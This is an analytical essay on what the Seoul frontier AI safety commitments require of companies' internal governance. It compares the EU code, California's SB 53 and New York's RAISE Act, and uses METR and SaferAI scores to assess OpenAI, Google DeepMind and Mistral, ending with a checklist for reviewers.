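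New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. The Seoul signatories also used the verb "adhere", but the Act adds a penalty for violations. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

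When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of this law in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they also gave New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could decide by regulation what a governance practice has to include. This is what Abbott and colleagues call delegation, which paragraph VI lacks. The department also has long experience with risk officers and audit committees.

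Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so overriding one would take Congress or a court.

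### Chinese commitments and a British proposal

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The commitments include setting up AI safety and risk management teams. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, compared the text with the Seoul commitments and found similar language, including promises to build organisational structures for the safety of advanced systems. Alibaba and DeepSeek have therefore made a related promise in China, although they have not agreed to paragraph VI.

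A team is easier to verify than a "framework", because an outsider can ask who is in it, but its existence is weak evidence that it has the computing power or standing to do its work. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, runs the alliance's secretariat. In July 2025 it launched an expanded version of the pledge, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), and said it would work with the signers on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice. Like paragraph VI, the pledge is self-regulation, but it has a standing body to follow it up, which the Seoul signatories never set up.

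The UK may try for a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

### What the later texts settle and what they leave open

The table sets the two regimes already in force beside the words of paragraph VI.

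| Paragraph VI | EU code | California's SB 53 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adhere" | The company regularly assesses whether it has followed its framework, records any failures and plans remedies | Breaking one's own framework can bring a fine | How demanding the framework has to be |
| "developing" | The framework must be approved at least two weeks before a model goes on the market | Large developers must publish a framework and implement it | Whether staff work as the document describes |
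| "continuously reviewing" | Every 12 months after a release, or sooner if something has undermined the framework | At least once a year | Which changes are "material" enough to trigger more |
| "roles, responsibilities" | Four responsibilities, allocated across the organisation | "Internal governance practices", with no roles specified | Who can stop a release |
| "sufficient resources" | Staff, money, information and computing power, "appropriate" for the risks | No requirement | How much is enough |

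Deadlines, intervals and lists of roles were evidently easy to add, since the EU code included them within fourteen months of Seoul. The amount of resources was harder to specify. The code defines "appropriate", but how many testers or chips a company needs is still a matter of judgement. The AI Office can now inspect the evidence and judge whether a company has enough, as bank supervisors do when a rule requires "sufficient" resources.

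### Reading the later rules back into paragraph VI

The best textual argument for using the EU code to explain what the Seoul signatories meant is in paragraph V, where they promised to "take into account emerging best practice" along with international standards and science. Paragraph VI commits them to adhere to paragraph V, so a practice that became standard in 2025 could affect whether a company is keeping its word in 2026.

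That argument is weaker than it first seems. In AGORA's copy of the text, the best practice concerns "AI risk identification, assessment, and mitigation", not corporate governance. The promise is also only to take the practice into account, so a company that considers it and rejects it for a good reason has kept its promise. Some parts of Commitment 8 do concern risk assessment. The expectation that an executive with no product duties should be responsible for risk assessments fits paragraph V well, because its purpose is to get an honest assessment. A board committee for oversight fits much less well.

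Nine of the twenty companies that accepted the Seoul commitments also accepted the code, little more than a year later. This overlap is another reason to connect the two texts, which cover the same subject, but it doesn't establish what the Seoul text means. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later practice can help interpret a treaty if it establishes their agreement about its meaning. The Seoul text isn't a treaty, but the condition is sensible, and nine of twenty companies don't meet it. The nine also signed the code to show compliance with the AI Act, its stated purpose, not to settle what they had meant in Seoul.

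Meta is the hardest case for reading the whole code into the Seoul commitment, because it agreed to paragraph VI and then refused to sign the code. Holding Meta to Measure 8.1 through Seoul would bind it to the text it turned down. The UK government's 2023 menu already offered board sign-off and separate roles, and the Seoul drafters left them out, which also weighs against reading them into paragraph VI. Companies will also be slower to make general promises if each new regulatory publication adds requirements to the ones they have already made.

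Later rules can still help show what the Seoul commitment requires, because what counts as "sufficient" depends on current facts, even though the word's meaning hasn't changed. Similarly, a landlord who promised in 1990 to keep a building safe can't rely on 1990 smoke alarms forever. The models of 2026 need more testing than those of 2024, and what other developers now do is good evidence of what adequate testing takes.

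The later texts are more useful as evidence of what the Seoul commitment means, and of what developers can do, than as a source of new duties. If Brackwater had agreed to the Seoul commitments but not to the EU code, it would not break paragraph VI by having no chief auditor, because nothing it agreed to requires one. But if it argued that "resources" means only salaries, and that its testers' lack of chips was therefore irrelevant, the code would be strong evidence against it, since it shows how people in the field use the word. And if Brackwater claimed that no developer could afford a risk executive with no product duties, its critics could point to competitors that had agreed to that arrangement as the standard one.

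California's SB 53 ties governance practices to the implementation of a company's risk processes, which supports reading "to do so" in the same way. But it can't show how much is "sufficient", because it refers back to the company's own framework.

Companies that signed the code have an easier way to show that they keep paragraph VI. A company that could show it meets Commitment 8 in practice would have clear roles and resources matched to its risks, and would probably satisfy the middle reading on both counts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows how this might look on paper. It draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53, and has separate sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. But a company can miss parts of Commitment 8 and still keep its Seoul promise. A critic who finds a gap in its European paperwork would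 have to show that the gap stopped the company from doing the work in paragraphs I to V.

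## Judging published company frameworks: a worked example

In December 2025 METR found accountability provisions in all twelve published safety frameworks. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the same twelve companies a median score of 20% on risk governance. A journalist could cite the first result to report that every company with a framework has accountability measures, or the second to report that most of them are failing at governance. METR and SaferAI read largely the same documents but asked different questions, which suit different readings of paragraph VI.

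### What METR and SaferAI measured

METR looked for nine elements that safety frameworks tend to share, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights. It defines the accountability element as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms" that help the company carry out its framework. METR records whether the element is present but doesn't grade it, so a company that hopes to set up an advisory board counts the same as one with a working committee. That is reasonable for METR's purpose of describing what the frameworks have in common.

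SaferAI graded the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Twenty of the criteria concern governance. On each criterion, a company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 50% means the framework covers the point in a structured way but leaves important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored governance first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

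SaferAI then combined the governance scores in six weighted groups. OpenAI's total, for example, comes from 28% for decision-making, 48% for advice and challenge, 25% for audit, 45% for oversight, 20% for culture and 53% for transparency:

0.25 × 28 + 0.20 × 48 + 0.20 × 25 + 0.20 × 45 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 53 ≈ 35

The twelve totals range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75%. Of all the parts of the study, governance has the widest gap between this best-practice score and the median. SaferAI suggests that this is because companies could borrow governance practices from other industries but mostly haven't, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

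A company can score low on this scale without breaching paragraph VI. Audit and oversight make up 40% of the governance marks, though paragraph VI mentions neither. A company with full marks for decision-making, advice and challenge, and zero for everything else, would score only 45%, which is still higher than every company's score except Anthropic's.

Neither study tests whether resources are sufficient. The closest of SaferAI's governance criteria is having an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources", and a framework can earn marks for this without giving any figures.

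### A pass rate for each reading

The table turns SaferAI's scores into a count of passes by applying a 50% pass mark, which is not SaferAI's own cut-off. It matches each test to one of the three readings of paragraph VI. The last column divides by all twenty signatories, including the eight that had no framework to score.

| Test | Reading it suits | Companies that pass | Share of 20 signatories |
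|---|---|---|---|
| The framework includes accountability provisions (METR) | Minimal | 12 | 60% |
| It defines a procedure for release decisions (SaferAI) | Middle | 10 | 50% |
| It gives key risks clear owners (SaferAI) | Middle | 3 | 15% |
| It provides for an executive risk officer (SaferAI) | Demanding | 1 | 5% |
| It involves internal audit (SaferAI) | Demanding | 1 | 5% |

Only Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA have clear risk owners. Of these, only Anthropic has a risk officer and only Microsoft has internal audit. No company passes all five tests.

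The middle reading requires a company to have a release procedure and to know when it will hold a model back. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine frameworks. Combining this with SaferAI's scores for release procedures leaves eight companies with both. xAI doesn't qualify because SaferAI gave its release procedure 10%, and Magic and NVIDIA don't because METR found no conditions for halting a release in their frameworks. Of the eight, only Anthropic and Microsoft also have clear risk owners.

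The counts depend on the pass mark, some much more than others. At 75%, six companies have a release procedure, one has clear risk owners, one has a risk officer and none has internal audit. Lowering the mark to 25% raises those counts to ten, five, four and three. Whatever the pass mark, far more companies describe how they decide on a release than name the people who own the risks.

Dividing by twenty gives the share of signatories that have shown the public each feature. It doesn't mean the other eight companies broke paragraph VI, which never required them to publish their internal arrangements. If the eight were left out, a company could improve the industry's average by publishing nothing. METR notes that two of them, IBM and Samsung, have at least published related documents.

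A pass rate can show how common a practice is, but judging one company requires reading its framework. The three cases below use three verdicts: kept, broken and not shown. "Not shown" is for a company that may well have the right arrangements but has published too little for an outsider to tell.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has two relevant documents. METR and SaferAI both assessed the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and the newer one refers readers to it for details of who decides what. The judgement therefore rests mainly on the 2025 text.

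The roles are unusually clear. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee. A board committee oversees the process. The table applies these roles to the five decisions involved in paragraphs I to IV.

| Decision | Who makes it under OpenAI's published text |
|---|---|
| Is the risk assessment complete? | The advisory group, which can ask for deeper tests |
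| Where are the thresholds? | The advisory group approves the analysis behind them; leadership decides on changes to the framework |
| Which safeguards apply? | Leadership, on the group's recommendation |
| Can the model go out? | Leadership; the board can reverse the decision |
| Should the company halt or withdraw it? | No separate owner, though leadership makes all final decisions |

The last row is the weakest. OpenAI committed to halting development of a model that reaches its highest threshold, called Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. But SaferAI found nothing in the framework about withdrawing a model already in use. The 2026 document partly fills the gap, because it describes response teams that contain safety incidents under a separate plan.

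The 2025 text makes leadership responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework. This gives the duty to someone who can approve the spending, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer only oversees the allocation. Leadership also decides on launches. Neither document gives an amount or a way to tell whether the amount is enough. The newer one discusses allocating resources only in its chapter on security.

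OpenAI promised to review its 2025 framework at least once a year. It promised to assess its 2026 framework at least every twelve months and to publish reasons for material changes within 30 days. The first yearly review of the 2025 framework was due in April 2026. OpenAI may have carried it out and changed nothing, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

OpenAI's handling of the Critical threshold is easier to check. In the 2025 text, it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". On 18 August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity while still linking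 to the April 2025 version. The rewritten framework doesn't appear to have come out since. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise, and it described stronger safeguards for Astra in the same announcement. But the review came later than the company had thought it should.

Other changes since METR and SaferAI did their work affect the roles. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams own the separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists.

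On the middle reading, the label hardly matters. Each risk needs an owner and someone has to consider all the risks together, which Jain does if OpenAI's account is right. A smaller question is whether anyone is still Head of Preparedness. The governance framework of May 2026 lists that post among those that can propose changes to the framework, but the spokesperson's statement didn't mention the post. Outsiders can't tell whether it is still filled, though OpenAI could easily clarify this.

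OpenAI has kept paragraph VI on the minimal reading. On the middle reading, its roles meet the standard on paper, with some doubt about withdrawal, but it has not shown its resources. It says it is devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, but that is hard to assess without a figure, particularly after the dispute over its 20% pledge. The review of its framework is under way but late.

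OpenAI fares worse under the demanding reading. Leadership appoints the advisory group and its chair, and can decide without the group. OpenAI says the group does not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". The group can give useful advice, but it does not provide independent challenge. The board committee is a better candidate for that role because it can demand reports and reverse a release. It is uncertain how much that power is worth, given what happened to the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. SaferAI also found no internal audit in the framework.

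OpenAI has since invited more outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This is real progress towards independent challenge. But the assessors examine how well models and safeguards work, so a shortage of staff or an ignored recommendation could easily fall outside their remit. Nothing OpenAI has announced about the pilot suggests that the assessors could stop a release.

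### Google DeepMind

METR and SaferAI both assessed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which was published in September 2025. The verdict here applies to that version and would need checking against any later one.

There is far less to judge in Google DeepMind's framework because version 3.0 no longer names the company's review councils. SaferAI gave the company 0% for clear risk owners, 0% for people who can challenge management and 12% for governance overall, the third-lowest score of the twelve. It gave 50% for the release procedure, so the company has described how it makes release decisions but not who makes them.

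SaferAI found no executive risk officer. METR found an update policy in every framework, including Google DeepMind's, but Google DeepMind refers changes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". It doesn't say which bodies these are, so a reader can't ask them what they decided.

On the minimal reading, Google DeepMind has kept its promise, since it has a written procedure and plainly employs people to work on safety. On the middle reading, the verdict for both roles and resources is "not shown" rather than "broken", because the councils may still meet. Google DeepMind also presents its framework as a complement to Google's existing safety practices, so some of the missing evidence may be in documents that neither METR nor SaferAI set out to assess.

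The verdict under the demanding reading is also "not shown". Alphabet, the parent company, is so large that it very likely has internal auditors, but they would also need to check that Google DeepMind follows its safety framework. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind only 10% on this criterion because the framework mentions governance reviews without identifying who carries them out.

Some officials probably know more. Google signed the EU code, so an inspector at the AI Office may be able to judge the middle reading when the public can't.

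### Mistral

Mistral is one of the six signatories that had not published a framework by September 2026, so there is no public text to check for roles, resources or review.

Mistral has broken the promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, unless it can show that its models were never frontier AI, which would be hard to reconcile with its decision to sign. It may still be complying with paragraph VI, because it could have a safety committee, a budget and a yearly review without publishing anything about them. Even on the minimal reading, then, the verdict is "not shown".

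A fair reviewer would record "not shown" on all three readings and note that the reason is Mistral's own failure to publish. The paragraphs have different contents, and a reviewer who marks Mistral as having no internal governance is claiming to know something nobody outside the company has seen. The better criticism is that Mistral undertook, in the opening lines of the commitments, to demonstrate how it meets them and hasn't done so, which means it can't expect the benefit of the doubt.

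Since METR's count, the changes have mostly been in the law. Mistral signed the EU code too, and if any of its models is advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, the company must give the AI Office a framework, even if it never publishes one.

| Company | Minimal reading | Middle reading | Demanding reading | What outsiders can't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept | Roles kept on paper; resources not shown; review under way but late | Not shown; the advisory group is not independent | Whether safety teams get what they ask for, and how often leadership overrules its advisers |
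| Google DeepMind | Kept | Not shown | Not shown | Which body reviews releases, and who can stop one |
| Mistral | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Whether any internal arrangement exists |

The table also shows that a company can look worse by publishing more. OpenAI's row contains the only specific criticism, because OpenAI disclosed that its leadership can bypass the advisory group. Google DeepMind may have the same rule without having published it. Reviewers should give OpenAI credit for the disclosure, or companies will learn to be vague.

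### Reasons to doubt a verdict based on documents

A company can publish a good promise and then not keep it. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that usually reports test results, although it had committed in its framework to share those results. SaferAI still gave the framework 75% for reporting publicly on risks, because it scored only the framework's text.

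The opposite mistake is to assume that a company lacks whatever it hasn't published. Until August 2026 OpenAI had not publicly named the executive to whom its work on catastrophic risks reported. A reviewer in July could have concluded that nobody was in overall charge, which was false by OpenAI's account. SaferAI accepts that it may underrate companies with strong practices and sparse documents, but replies that its criteria cover things companies ought to publish. That is a fair basis for criticizing a document, but it doesn't settle whether a company has kept the commitment in paragraph VI.

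Scorers also disagree. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind overall, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI's explanation is that it focuses on explicit commitments, where Meta does better, while the other two also consider evidence such as safety research. Neither approach is wrong, but a company's rank depends heavily on which one the scorer uses.

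Reviewers can also have ties to the companies they review. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which then came second on governance with 38%. The score may be deserved, since G42 describes a risk committee with named posts and a yearly external audit. METR is now one of the assessors in OpenAI's pilot. Companies are likely to seek help with these documents from the groups that have enough expertise to judge them, so the practical answer is for reviewers to publish their scoring reasons in full, as SaferAI did for all 780 of its scores.

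### The companies' side

Developers have several good reasons to publish less than reviewers would like, and paragraph VII allows for two, added risk and commercial secrecy. The names of the engineers who guard model weights would help a thief decide whom to bribe, and a detailed list of the tests a safety team had no time to run would help someone looking for a weak point. The exact number of chips a company uses for testing might count as a commercial secret, since a rival could use it to estimate how many chips the company has in total.

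OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for test results and safeguards, which OpenAI may redact or summarise "to protect intellectual property or safety". Paragraph VII is stricter because it requires companies to weigh commercial secrecy against the public benefit of disclosure, a step OpenAI's wording doesn't mention.

Fines for breaking a published framework, as in California, give companies another reason to be cautious about what they commit to. SaferAI concedes that detailed commitments may create liability, but thinks this is the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. Both points are right, so when a voluntary framework is also legally enforceable, the need for accountability calls for detailed commitments while the risk of liability discourages them.

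Detail also goes out of date. If the Head of Preparedness post no longer exists, OpenAI's governance framework was inaccurate within about two months. A company that reorganises every few months could reasonably refer to a "governance function" and keep the current organisation chart elsewhere.

These reasons justify withholding budgets, named security staff and test details much better than they justify withholding the basic structure. Microsoft scored 90% for describing its governance publicly, and OpenAI, G42, Naver and Amazon each scored 75%. Since five developers already publish this kind of information, a sixth would struggle to argue that naming its release committee would expose a secret. Companies can also easily keep the details current by publishing them on a dated web page and updating it whenever their organisation changes.

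SaferAI also openly describes its criteria as aspirational, a benchmark borrowed from industries that had decades to develop their practices. A company could fairly object to anyone who presents a score of 20% as the share of its Seoul commitments it has met. A simple way for a company to rebut a low score is to state who makes each of the five decisions. The remaining question would be whether that arrangement is good enough.

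### A checklist for reviewers

1. Choose a reading of paragraph VI and write it down before opening any company's documents.
2. Collect every relevant document in force on the day of the review, with its version number and date, and save copies. Check whether earlier scores refer to older versions.
3. For each of the five decisions (whether the assessment is complete, where the thresholds lie, which safeguards apply, whether to release, and when to halt or withdraw), copy out the words that identify who decides. Where there are none, write "not stated" and not "nobody".
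4. Check that the posts and committees in the text still exist.
5. Find out who must provide the resources. Ask the company for the test plan and results from its last major release, and for any request for staff or computing power that management refused.
6. Compare the date of the last review with the interval the company promised, and with the date of its latest release or threshold crossing.
7. Pick one recent release and compare what the company did with what it had written.
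8. Put each "not stated" to the company. If it declines to answer, record whether it gave added risk or commercial secrecy as the reason, and whether other developers publish the same information.
9. Record "kept", "broken" or "not shown" separately for roles, resources and review, with the date and the evidence. Use "broken" only where there is evidence of a failure.
10. When comparing companies, include the signatories with no framework in the total, and disclose any work done for the companies under review.
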